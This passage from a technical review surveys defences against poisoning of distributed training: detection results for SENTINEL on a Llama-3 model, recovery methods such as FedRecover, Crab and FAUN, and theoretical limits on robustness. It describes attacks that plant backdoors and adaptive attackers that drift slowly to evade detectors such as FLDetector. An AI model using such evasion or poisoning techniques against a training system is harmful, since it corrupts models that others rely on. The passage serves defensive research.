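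In the main test, they trained a Llama-3 language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages. Two of the eight workers at each stage were malicious, though only a quarter of the attackers were active at the same time. Training lasted 5,000 steps. The table gives the final validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts new text. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82. The table's F1 score combines the share of flagged workers who were malicious with the share of malicious workers who were flagged, and a perfect score is 100.

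| What the attacker sends | F1 score | Loss, no defence | Loss, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100 | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 94.1 | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations: noise that mimics real values | 100 | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Activations: true values plus noise | 88.0 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Gradients: all ones | 94.1 | 10.63 | 3.82 |
| Gradients: values from 100 steps earlier | 100 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
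| Gradients: noise that mimics real values | 88.4 | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Gradients: 10 per cent of signs flipped | 0 | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Gradients: all signs reversed | 0 | 3.89 | 3.89 |

SENTINEL stopped all the attacks that would have ruined the model, and usually banned activation attackers within about seven steps. The running average was essential, because when the verifiers compared workers only with the current step's average, most of the workers they flagged were honest, and the loss under one attack rose to 6.25.

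But SENTINEL missed every attack that flipped the signs of gradients, probably because gradients vary so much between batches that their running average is close to zero. If the average is 0.1, a true value of 5 is 4.9 away from it and a reversed value of −5 is 5.1 away, so the two are hard to tell apart by distance. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that attacks which escape detection do limited damage. The damage is still not negligible, since a loss of 3.98 instead of 3.82 means that the model gives the correct next token about 15 per cent less probability on average.

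Larger tests gave mixed results. On a model of about 4 billion parameters, with three of the eight workers at each stage malicious, SENTINEL caught 69 per cent of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught none of the workers that added noise to activations, though the loss rose by only about 0.02.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that kept its own running average and sent values that drifted away from it towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught every such attacker, but one that drifted more slowly might still escape detection. Their theorem shows that if the attacker stays below a fixed threshold, training still converges to a region around a solution, with the region's size proportional to the threshold. The theorem only covers the training loss, so it gives little protection against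 a backdoor, which can leave the loss almost unchanged. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL doesn't address.

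## Rebuilding the global model after an attack is found

Detectors often need many rounds of updates before they can tell a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data. By the time an operator has a list of attackers, their updates have already changed the model, and expelling the attackers doesn't reverse those changes. The safest remedy is to start again from fresh weights without them, but every honest participant then has to repeat all its work. With 80 honest phones and 2,000 rounds, the phones would have to compute and upload 160,000 updates again.

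Restoring a copy of the model from before the attack would take less work, but the server often doesn't know when the attack began. If the attackers were there from the first round, no clean trained copy exists. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proposes replaying the whole training without the attackers, with the server estimating most of the honest clients' updates itself.

### Estimating an honest update

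In FedRecover, the server stores the global model w̄_t and every participant's update ḡ_t for each round t of the original training. Once it has a list of attackers, it drops their records, returns to the initial weights and runs the training again, using predicted updates in place of real ones. VERT also predicts updates, but only to judge the real ones. Unlike HealSplit's generated embeddings, each FedRecover prediction starts from an update that a particular participant sent.

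The server can't reuse the stored updates unchanged. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting models did little better than random guessing. An update is computed for one particular model and may move a different model in the wrong direction. Suppose the best value for a weight is 1, and the attackers moved it from 0 to 3. The honest participants' later updates all push the weight down. If the server starts again from 0 and applies them, the weight falls below 0, further from 1.

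FedRecover therefore corrects each stored update for the difference between the two models:

ĝ_t = ḡ_t + H(ŵ_t − w̄_t)

Here ŵ_t is the recovered model, and H is the curvature of the participant's loss, which measures how fast the gradient changes with the weights. Suppose that for one weight the stored update is 0.8, the curvature is 2, and the recovered weight is 0.1 lower than the stored one. The estimated update is 0.8 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.6. This is exact if, for example, the participant's loss is (w − 0.1)², the stored weight is 0.5 and the recovered weight is 0.4, because the gradient, 2(w − 0.1), is 0.8 at the stored weight and 0.6 at the recovered one.

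When the curvature varies, the formula is still exact if H is the average curvature along the straight line between the two models. The server can't calculate that average without the participant's data. It also couldn't store H, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

FedRecover instead uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that approximates H from a few known differences. For example, if the two models differed by −0.2 in an earlier round and the participant's exact updates differed by −0.4, the curvature in that direction was about 2. FedRecover keeps two such pairs of differences for each participant. L-BFGS starts by assuming the same curvature in every direction, then corrects it in the few directions the pairs cover. The estimate is therefore likely to be good while the two models keep differing in similar directions, and worse when they differ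 in a new one.

Each participant needs its own approximation. FLDetector, which flagged honest participants in the FedREDefense tests, predicts updates with the same formula but uses one H for all participants. Cao and colleagues found that sharing one H could reduce a recovered model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing.

### When participants still have to compute

The pairs must come from updates that participants really compute, so FedRecover asks for exact updates on four occasions:

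- **Warm-up:** all remaining participants compute the first 20 rounds, which supplies the first pairs.
- **Periodic correction:** they compute every tenth round after that, which replaces old pairs with new ones.
- **Abnormality fixing:** if any number in an estimate is too large, the server asks that participant for the real update. It sets the limit so that at most one in a million numbers in the stored honest updates would exceed it in any round.
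- **Final tuning:** they compute the last five rounds, so that training doesn't end on an estimate.

In a run of 2,000 rounds, 222 (20 + 197 + 5) are scheduled as exact rounds, or 11 per cent. This saves participants just under 89 per cent of the retraining work. Abnormality fixing reduces the saving slightly, and Cao and colleagues measured savings of 87 to 89 per cent on MNIST.

They also removed the later steps one at a time. The table gives test error and the participants' saving, in per cent, after an untargeted attack on MNIST and on Purchase, a set of shopping records.

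| Version | MNIST error | MNIST saving | Purchase error | Purchase saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No periodic correction | 37 | 93 | 35 | 97 |
| No abnormality fixing | 26 | 89 | 14 | 88 |
| No final tuning | 9 | 88 | 18 | 86 |
| Complete | 7 | 88 | 13 | 86 |

Another version kept the scheduled exact rounds but skipped the estimated ones, and its error on MNIST was 61 per cent. Most of the recovery in this set-up therefore came from the estimated rounds.

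The method reduces the load on participants but requires the server to store their updates, which took up to 200 GB in these experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million participants who each take part in 100 rounds would require about 100 TB, even with a small image network. The stored updates also create a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

### How close the recovered model comes

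Cao and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between the recovered model ŵ_t and the model w_t that retraining would give:

‖ŵ_t − w_t‖ ≤ q^t ‖ŵ_0 − w_0‖ + ηM(1 − q^t)/(1 − q), with q = √(1 − ημ)

In this formula, η is the learning rate, M is the largest error in any estimated update, and μ is the lowest curvature of any participant's loss. The first term is zero if both runs start from the same weights, and otherwise it shrinks with every round. The second term levels off at about 2M/μ when the learning rate is small. For example, if M is 0.01 and μ is 0.5, the two models end up within about 0.04 of each other. With perfect estimates, they converge to the same model.

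The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and smooth, that the server uses plain averaging and a small enough learning rate, and that the detector caught every attacker. It also leaves out abnormality fixing, without which the error on MNIST rose from 7 to 26 per cent. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the bound doesn't cover the paper's own experiments, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. An operator also can't use the bound to decide how often to ask for exact updates, because the proof allows for an error of M in every round, including the exact ones.

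The FedRecover experiments covered four datasets and three aggregation rules. In one test on MNIST, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1 per cent, with a test error of 7 per cent, but FedRecover required 88 per cent less work from the participants than retraining did.

### A shorter retraining may do as well

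*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 50 papers had tested their defences, then re-tested three methods, including FedRecover. It confirmed FedRecover's good results on MNIST, where an attack had lowered accuracy from 92 to 80 per cent and FedRecover brought it back to 91. Results were worse on harder data. On CIFAR-10, the recovered model was 19 points less accurate than the original model without an attack. The gap was 11 points on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits that divides naturally by writer. FedRecover fell short on both datasets even when nobody had attacked the original training, so its own estimates must have caused part of the loss.

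They also compared FedRecover with retraining for the same number of exact rounds. In a run of 200 rounds (the length they used for FEMNIST), FedRecover used exact updates in 40 of them (20 per cent) and reached about 76 per cent accuracy. Retraining for 40 rounds reached about 80 per cent.

This seems to contradict the 61 per cent error that Cao and colleagues got from exact rounds alone. The difference is probably due to how much training each participant did per round. In the FedRecover experiments, each participant processed one small batch per round, so 222 rounds amounted to 222 small steps. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues had participants train on all their data each round, so 40 rounds amounted to a lot of training. Longer rounds require more computation. Cao and colleagues found that retraining with 50 batches per round needed 35 per cent less communication than FedRecover but over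 30 times as much computation. An operator whose participants already train on all their data each round should probably try a short retraining first.

FedRecover is also poorly suited to large networks of phones. Each phone takes part in only a few rounds, so the server has little history to use in estimating that phone's updates. Khan and colleagues consider FedRecover incompatible with such networks.

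### Crab: storing less and starting later

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed Crab, which recovers the model using only part of the training history and without returning to the initial weights. The server holds recent rounds in a temporary buffer until the loss has fallen by 10 per cent, then keeps the 60 per cent of those rounds in which the model changed most. From each round it keeps, it stores only the 70 per cent of participants' updates that were closest in direction to the average. Crab therefore stores 42 per cent (0.6 × 0.7) of what FedRecover would.

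Choosing participants by their similarity to the average may disadvantage honest ones with unusual data, since their updates are the most likely to point in a different direction. If half the participants are malicious, their updates also influence the average.

Once the attackers have been identified, the server returns to the latest stored model that they had not yet affected much. For each stored round, it calculates how much the combined update changes when the attackers are left out, and it keeps a running total of these changes. It can use a model if the total is at most 30 per cent of the honest participants' accumulated influence. Suppose the totals are 2 for the attackers and 10 for the honest participants after the fourth stored round, and 5 and 14 after the fifth. The ratio rises from 20 to about 36 per cent, so the server returns to the model from the fourth round.

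The honest participants then train from that model. The server keeps the direction of each new update but rescales it to the length of the update it had stored for that round. If the stored update had length 5 and the new one has length 2, the server multiplies the new one by 2.5. Participants have to train in every recovery round, but there are fewer rounds. FedEraser, a method from 2021, introduced this kind of correction but stored rounds at fixed intervals.

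Jiang and colleagues tested Crab with 20 participants over 40 rounds of training, of which it stored about 24. It rolled the model back to rounds 5 to 7 when few participants were malicious, but to round 2 or 3 when half were, so most of the saving came from storing fewer rounds. On MNIST, with half the participants planting a backdoor, accuracy was 46.69 per cent before recovery, 88.11 per cent after recovery with Crab and 93.28 per cent after retraining. Each round on MNIST took 0.68 seconds with Crab and 1.47 seconds with retraining. The times were closer on CIFAR-10, at 11.64 and 12.14 seconds.

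In these tests, FedRecover took longer per round than retraining on all three datasets, at 2.67 seconds on MNIST and 15.14 seconds on CIFAR-10. FedRecover saves participants work, but the server's estimates can take longer than the training they replace.

The paper calls Crab's recovery certified because a theorem bounds its distance from a retrained model. In the proof, however, the "retrained" model also starts from the rolled-back weights. Any poison in those weights affects both models and doesn't show up in the distance between them, so the bound can't certify that the attackers' influence has gone. The bound also grows with the number of rounds, because it adds up how far each model could have moved from the common start.

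### PDLRecover: keeping the history private

*PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts FedRecover to networks that have no server. The participants in such a network would have to store each other's updates, which can reveal private data. PDLRecover therefore uses Shamir secret sharing (1979) to split each update into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined.

Suppose two participants hold the secrets 5 and 3. The first chooses the line 5 + 2x and hands out its values at x = 1 and x = 2, which are 7 and 9. A single value reveals nothing about the 5, because a line through one point can have any value at x = 0. The second participant chooses 3 + 4x and hands out 7 and 11. Whoever holds the pieces for x = 1 adds them to get 14, and the holder of the pieces for x = 2 gets 20. The line through these two sums has the value 8 at x = 0. This is 5 + 3, so the group learns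 the total without learning either secret. (The real method does this arithmetic in a finite number system and can use curves that take more than two pieces to reconstruct.)

Participants store each sender's pieces separately. After identifying an attacker, they leave its pieces out of the sums and rebuild the model with FedRecover's formula. In a run of 1,000 rounds, they compute exact updates in the first 25 rounds, the last 25 and one in every 30 in between, for a total of 81 rounds.

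The weak point of PDLRecover is its curvature estimate. Secret sharing works for sums, but L-BFGS also multiplies and divides the differences between updates, so running it on the pieces and combining the results doesn't generally give the same answer as running it on the real values. The paper's proof defines the combined result as the approximate curvature, but doesn't show that it is close to what L-BFGS would have calculated from the real values.

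In tests with 200 participants, of whom up to 60 planted a backdoor, PDLRecover reached about 91 per cent accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, compared with 93 per cent for retraining. On HAR, a set of phone-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and sitting, it reached 92 per cent, compared with 94. PDLRecover took about a third less time than retraining, a modest saving given that it skips over 90 per cent of the exact rounds. Participants have to make the estimates themselves, whereas in FedRecover the server does this. Li and colleagues report accuracy after recovery but not how often the backdoor still worked.

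### FAUN: pushing the model away from the attack

This kind of recovery is a form of federated unlearning, which tries to remove one participant's contribution from a trained model. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy laws that let people demand that a company delete their data. Cao and colleagues suggest that FedRecover could also help honest participants who leave and want their contributions removed. However, a deletion request calls for a model with no trace of the data, whereas a repaired model may keep a trace of an attacker's data if it does no harm.

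Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, start from the poisoned model itself. Their method, FAUN, needs only the malicious participants' last ten updates and a small clean dataset on the server. The server averages each attacker's updates to get ḡ_i. It then looks for the extra change δ_i, of length at most 1, that makes

L(w − ḡ_i − δ_i)

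as large as possible, where L is the loss on the clean data. The sum ḡ_i + δ_i is an exaggerated version of the attack. The server averages these sums over the attackers and moves the model the opposite way in each of the first ten recovery rounds, while honest participants also train. The honest participants then continue alone for another 40 rounds. (The equations as printed would move the model in the harmful direction, so anyone implementing FAUN from the paper has to reverse a sign.)

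The next table gives results on MNIST with six attackers among 20 participants. FAUN ran for 50 rounds, while retraining and the other methods ran for 200.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Time (seconds) | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 124 | 97.3% | 0.5% |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 | 90.4% | 0.5% |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 490 | 91.8% | 1.1% |
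| Crab | 93.6% | 376 | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 406 | 97.8% | 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10, FAUN raised accuracy after an untargeted attack from 31.3 to 82.2 per cent, close to the 84.5 per cent reached by retraining.

The same experiments show that a method can repair the model and still leave detectable traces of the malicious participants' data. FedEraser removed the backdoor almost as well as FAUN. But after recovery from the untargeted attack, a test for whether the malicious participants' data had been in the training set was right 69.3 per cent of the time with FedEraser and 51.9 per cent with FAUN. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

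FAUN's speed advantage may be smaller than it looks. Retraining took about two seconds per round, so 50 rounds would have taken about 100 seconds, less than FAUN's 124. Khan and colleagues reached 98 per cent on MNIST in 50 rounds without an attack, in a similar set-up. Retraining for 50 rounds might therefore have matched FAUN, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

A simpler option for a server with clean data is to continue training the poisoned model on that data. Cao and colleagues found that this worked about as well as FedRecover on MNIST with 1,000 clean examples, but much worse when the clean examples had a different mix of digits from the participants' data. FAUN uses its clean data only to exaggerate the attack, so it may be less sensitive to such differences.

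### Going back to a saved copy

A rollback is simple, but it discards every update made after the saved copy, including the honest ones. Suppose 20 of 100 participants start an attack in round 60 and the server discovers it in round 90. Going back to round 60 discards 600 malicious updates and 2,400 honest ones. FedRecover would keep and adjust the 2,400 honest updates. A rollback loses fewer honest updates if the server checks the model more often, and two recent methods check it after every step.

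Assumpcao and Villas presented FPP at a conference in 2024 and in a 2025 paper, *Fast, Private, and Protected*. They designed it for servers that use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates and reveals only their sum. FedRecover can't work on these servers because it needs each participant's own updates.

In each round, nine participants measure the current model's loss on their own data. If the average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores the approved copy. It also multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in the failed round by 0.85, because it can't identify who caused the failure. After a successful round, it multiplies the reputations of those who trained by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Participants with low reputations are less likely to be among the next nine. The six of those nine with the highest losses train the model.

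With one attacker among 12 participants, FPP ended near 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as without an attack. The trimmed mean also got close to 80, but plain averaging failed completely. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while honest participants' stayed at 0.85 or above. A drop that large takes at least 18 penalties, and with each one the server also threw away a round of work by the honest participants who trained alongside the attacker.

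The attackers in these tests sent noise or reversed gradients, but an attacker could also report a false loss. Suppose the last approved loss was 0.8, so the limit is 1.0. If eight participants report 0.8 and the ninth reports 10, the average is 1.82 and the server cancels a good round. Reporting a high loss also improves that participant's chance of being chosen to train next. An attacker could instead raise the loss by 20 per cent per round. Each round would pass because the server compares it only with the last approved one. The loss would double in four rounds. A backdoor would barely change the loss, and Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work.

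*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) uses rollback against backdoors in split learning systems where participants take turns training. After each turn, the server examines how its layers changed. One test converts the changes into frequencies and compares them, and the other measures how far the layers' weights rotated. If the latest copy looks suspicious, the server goes back through earlier ones until it finds one that appears benign, and the next participant continues from there.

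Rollback is much more precise when participants take turns, because each copy differs from the previous one by a single participant's work. When participants train in parallel, every new copy mixes honest and malicious contributions. Dou and colleagues say that SafeSplit can't be applied to parallel training because Rieger and colleagues designed it for the U-shaped variant with one participant at a time. They also report that their own defence, SecureSplit, beat SafeSplit in the setting SafeSplit was designed for.

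### When the detector misses the attackers

FedRecover, Crab, PDLRecover and FAUN all need a list of malicious participants. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with faulty lists and found it about as accurate as retraining when the detector missed up to half the attackers, except with plain averaging, where it was less accurate once the detector missed 40 per cent or more. But retraining used the same faulty lists, so the result shows only that FedRecover's estimates added little to the damage from the missed attackers.

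They explain this result by noting that missed attackers can act in only a few exact rounds. However, the server also estimates updates for these attackers, and each estimate starts from the false update the attacker originally sent. The estimated rounds therefore also reintroduce some of the original poisoning.

Khan and colleagues tested how an attacker could evade FLDetector and get into the recovery. FLDetector predicts each participant's next update by adding the curvature times the latest change in the global model to the participant's last update. It flags participants whose actual updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. The adaptive attacker makes the same prediction and adds a harmful change about as large as the average prediction error across all participants. If the prediction is 0.6 and updates usually differ from it by 0.05, the attacker sends 0.65. The next prediction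 starts from 0.65, so the attacker can move another 0.05 without standing out.

On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught no attackers and flagged no honest participants, whether attackers made up 5 or 20 per cent of participants. It also missed every attacker in a simpler test that added slight noise to the images or labels, so the adaptive attack wasn't the only reason it failed. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between real people's handwriting, which make honest updates vary so much that malicious ones don't stand out. In one MNIST test, with 20 per cent of participants malicious, FLDetector again missed every attacker and flagged 45 per cent of the honest participants.

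If the list is empty, FedRecover has nobody to remove. Khan and colleagues didn't report an accuracy for that case, but they tested partly wrong lists on FEMNIST, with 60 attackers among 300 participants.

| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 82% |
| Poisoned model, no recovery | 66% |
| FedRecover, all attackers known | 74% |
| FedRecover, 30% of attackers missed and 30% of honest participants removed | 67% |
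| The same with 20 warm-up rounds instead of 10 | 70% |

The faulty list left 18 attackers among the remaining 186 participants, which halved the malicious share to just under 10 per cent, but it also removed 72 honest participants. Recovery required storage and computation, yet the recovered model was only one percentage point more accurate than the poisoned one. A detector that misclassified half the attackers and half the honest participants was no better than chance and left the malicious share at 20 per cent. After recovery with that detector, every participant's accuracy was below the poisoned model's overall 66 per cent.

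An operator should therefore put more effort into checking the list than into choosing among recovery methods. Ordinary test results won't reveal a remaining backdoor, so it helps to use evidence that an attacker can't alter by adjusting its updates. Cao and colleagues mention IP addresses, network behaviour and social connections, which can expose fake participants. These signals are less likely to reveal a genuine participant whose device an attacker has taken over.

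## How much corruption any recovery method can tolerate

Some of the failures described so far came from weak detectors or badly trained networks, and a better design might avoid them. Others would occur with any method, however much computation or stored history the server has, because the messages it receives don't determine the answer.

### Two truths behind the same messages

Suppose four participants each report the best value for one weight. Two report 0 and two report 10. The right answer is 0 if the first pair is honest and 10 if the second pair is. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so a fixed rule must give the same answer. An answer of 0 is off by 10 in one case, a compromise of 5 is off by 5 in both, and choosing at random is right at most half the time. The attackers could have reported any number instead of 10, so the error has no upper limit.

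The indistinguishability argument requires only that the attackers can make their false intermediate data as consistent as the true data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the same problem for data points. If half of the points are real and the fake half has the same distribution, shifted by a large amount, nothing in the data shows which half is real. Stored history doesn't solve this problem if the attackers have kept their false data consistent since the first round.

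An honest majority does break it when all honest participants report the same value. When they don't, a majority may not be enough.

### The redundancy that exact recovery needs

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, worked out when the server can find exactly the model it would have found without the attackers. This model, the honest optimum, is the w that minimises the sum of the honest participants' losses, where L_i(w) is the loss of participant i. Suppose at most f of the n participants are malicious and the losses are convex and differentiable. The server can then guarantee to find the honest optimum if and only if the losses have 2f-redundancy, meaning that the total loss of any n − 2f honest participants has exactly the same minimum points as the total loss of all the honest participants.

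The number of attackers, f, must be subtracted twice from the number of participants, n. The server can't expect more than n − f participants to agree, because the f attackers may dissent. But f of the n − f participants who agree may be attackers, and the dissenters may be honest. That leaves n − 2f honest participants in the group, and their data must be enough to determine the answer.

With four participants and one attacker, any two honest participants must be enough. In the table, A, B and C are honest and D is the attacker. The first four columns show where each participant's reported loss is lowest. "Up to 2" means a loss such as max(0, w − 2)², which is lowest at every w up to 2. The last column lists the values that minimise the total loss of every pair within some group of three.

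| A | B | C | D (false) | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| up to 2 | 2 or more | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| up to 2 | 2 or more | up to 2 | −5 | 2 and −5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | none |

If A's loss rules out values above 2, B's rules out values below 2 and C's has its minimum at 2, the honest participants hold different information, but any two of them still determine the answer. If C instead has the same kind of loss as A, only B rules out low values. D's false −5 then fits A and C, and the server can't tell whether D is lying and the honest optimum is 2, or B is lying and it is −5. Gupta and Vaidya prove that redundancy is necessary by constructing this kind of situation whenever it is missing.

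In the last row, the honest optimum is 2, but the honest pairs have minima at 1.5, 2 and 2.5. If A were the attacker instead of D, the honest optimum would be about 3.67. Any answer the server gives is therefore at least 0.83 from one of these two possible optima.

Gupta and Vaidya prove that redundancy is also sufficient by giving an algorithm. The server looks for a group of n − f participants and a single point that minimises the total loss of every subgroup of n − 2f within it. The honest participants form such a group, so the search always succeeds. Any group it finds contains at least n − 2f honest participants, and by redundancy the point that minimises their total loss is the honest optimum.

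This algorithm is mainly useful as a proof. The server needs every participant's complete loss function, which can reveal a great deal about the private data. With 20 participants and five attackers, there are 15,504 possible groups, each with 3,003 subgroups. Practical gradient-based methods need conditions beyond redundancy. For example, the method in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) also requires a positive "fault-tolerance margin" that depends on the losses and the number of attackers.

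Gupta and Vaidya point out that the same arithmetic applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct t wrong symbols only if any two valid codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 places. DRACO, which uses 2s + 1 copies of each gradient, is the case where one honest machine is enough to determine the answer. CoPur's condition on its learned subspace is a version for embeddings that takes the size of each difference into account. In *Impact of Redundancy on Resilience in Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2022), the condition with r unresponsive participants and f lying ones concerns groups of n − r − 2f, so each unresponsive participant reduces the group size by one and each lying participant reduces it by two. With ten participants, of whom two lie and one is unresponsive, five honest ones must be enough to determine the answer.

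Exact redundancy is rare in real data, but there are weaker versions. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes one that lets the minima of different groups lie up to ε apart, though the answer is then only approximate. Gupta and Vaidya also offer a guarantee that needs no redundancy, provided losses are never negative. The server picks the n − f participants whose total loss can go lowest and returns the point that minimizes it. Suppose the honest losses are (w − 1)², (w − 2)² and (w − 9)², and the attacker reports (w − 1.5)². The server picks the three with minima at 1, 1.5 and 2 and returns 1.5, although the honest optimum is 4. The guarantee allows this because it covers all but f of the honest participants, and the one left out here could be the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

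### How differences between honest participants lower the limit

A server can't always tell an attacker from an honest participant with unusual data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this difficulty into a lower bound. Let δ be the malicious share, ζ² the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest mean, and μ the lowest curvature of the losses. For any algorithm, there are problems on which its loss ends up above the minimum by at least a constant times

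δζ²/μ

More rounds of training don't reduce this error. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) separate it from the ordinary optimisation error, which shrinks as participants compute more gradients. They prove lower bounds on both errors and give methods that come close to these bounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues also devised the mimic attack, in which every malicious participant copies the messages of one honest participant. With five attackers among 25 participants and MNIST divided unevenly by digit, plain averaging reached 93 per cent accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 64 per cent and Krum 37 per cent. Each false message is identical to one that an honest participant sent, so a method that looks for implausible values has no basis for changing it. The damage comes from counting one participant's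 data six times. Averaging the messages in random pairs before applying the median raised the median's accuracy to 79 per cent.

The bound with ζ² assumes that honest gradients never differ by more than a fixed amount, which is false even for simple linear regression. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, instead let the differences grow with the average gradient:

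average of ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

Here g_i is an honest participant's gradient and g is the honest average. G measures the disagreement that remains at the honest optimum, where g is zero. B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

This threshold is called the breakdown point. It is the familiar one half when B = 0 and one third when B = 1.

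A simplified version of their proof shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a third of the participants have losses with a minimum at 0, another third have equally steep losses with a minimum at 10, and the rest have flat losses because their data reveal almost nothing about this weight. Either of the first two groups could be the attackers. The server cannot tell which, just as it cannot with two reports of 0 and two of 10, even though only a third of the participants are malicious.

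In this example B is 1, because half of the honest participants have a gradient of 2g and the other half have a gradient of zero, so the mean is g and the average squared distance from it is g². More generally, if a share p of the honest participants have steep losses, then B² = (1 − p)/p. A tie occurs when there are as many attackers as honest participants with steep losses, so p = f/(n − f). Substituting gives f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

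Below the breakdown point, some error still remains. Allouah and colleagues show that for some problems the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least

(G²/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

The third column of the next table gives the second factor for 20 attackers among 100 participants. The last column gives the malicious share below which a clipping rule from *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) has a guarantee. These shares follow from the rule's published error coefficient.

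| B | Breakdown point | Error factor, 20 of 100 malicious | Share with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 1.33 | 13% |
| 2 | 17% | unlimited | 9% |

In the range between the second and last columns, nobody has proved robust training impossible, but this rule has no guarantee either. Real systems may fail somewhere in that range. Allouah and colleagues gave each honest participant images of only one MNIST digit and tested four robust rules. All four failed once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B of about 1.4, though the rules themselves may account for part of the failure.

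Observing participants for longer lets a server average out only one kind of difference between them. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) show in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that if participants send a running average of their gradients, the error from random sampling within each participant's data disappears in the long run, but the error from real differences between their data remains. The remaining error is proportional to κG²/(1 − κB²), where κ measures how far a robust rule's output can be from the honest mean, and they prove that no better bound holds for all rules with the same κ. In their MNIST tests, robust averaging left an error of this kind even with no attackers.

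Training faster may also lower the tolerable share of malicious participants, though nobody has shown that this trade-off is unavoidable. Gaucher and colleagues compare guarantees for plain gradient descent and for accelerated methods, which need fewer rounds. If the highest curvature of the loss is 100 times the lowest, gradient descent is guaranteed to tolerate a malicious share of around 1 per cent in the worst case, and their accelerated method around 0.1 per cent (ignoring constant factors). Guarantees for earlier accelerated methods covered 0.01 per cent or less.

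The permanent error can be avoided if a single model fits every honest participant's data perfectly, because all their gradients are zero at that model and so G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers, as long as B and the share of malicious participants are small enough. Large neural networks often have enough capacity to fit the data this well.

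However, the result gives no protection against backdoors. A large network usually has many sets of weights that fit the honest data equally well, and any of them satisfies the theorem's guarantee, even though some may contain a backdoor. The theorem also concerns the training loss, whereas operators care about performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) analyses generalisation and finds that arbitrary false messages hurt it more than poisoned training data do.

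### Information that only one participant has

In vertical learning, the participants' data may be complementary instead of redundant. In the extreme case, the mall and the bank each hold one bit, set by an independent coin toss, and the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Given only the mall's bit, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so once the server loses the bank's bit, no method can predict the label correctly more than half the time.

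Even a million clean training examples don't help. All four combinations of bits are equally common, so an autoencoder has no regularity to learn, and a forged bit always produces a combination that looks normal. The bank can make every prediction wrong by flipping its bit each time, without knowing the mall's bit. A server that ignored the bank would have 50 per cent accuracy instead of zero.

Now suppose the video platform holds a third bit, the exclusive-or of the other two. The valid combinations are 000, 011, 101 and 110. If one bit is missing, the server can compute it from the other two. If one bit is false, the server may receive 111, which is invalid, but flipping any one of the three bits would make it valid. The server can therefore detect the error but can't correct it unless other evidence, such as a security alert at the bank, identifies the liar.

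One unidentified lie among three parties can be corrected only if any two valid combinations of their data differ in all three places, which means each party's data must determine everyone else's. This holds if all three have the same bit, but then they would have little reason to collaborate. Gupta and Vaidya describe the equivalent result for n sensors that each observe part of a system. If t of them are faulty, the server can work out the system's state only if any n − 2t working sensors are enough to determine it.

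Most real data fall between these extremes. If the platform's bit matched the bank's 80 per cent of the time, with the mismatches occurring at random, the server could predict the label correctly 80 per cent of the time without the bank. In general, no reconstruction can outperform the best model that uses only the honest participants' data, unless the corrupted embedding still contains part of the true one.

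An operator can estimate this ceiling before any attack by training a model without each participant in turn. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Sun and colleagues, where each participant held half of each image, a model using one participant was about 12 points less accurate than a model using both. A better network might narrow that gap, but any claim that a recovery method could close it completely from one half of each image would be doubtful.

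### What trusted data changes when attackers are the majority

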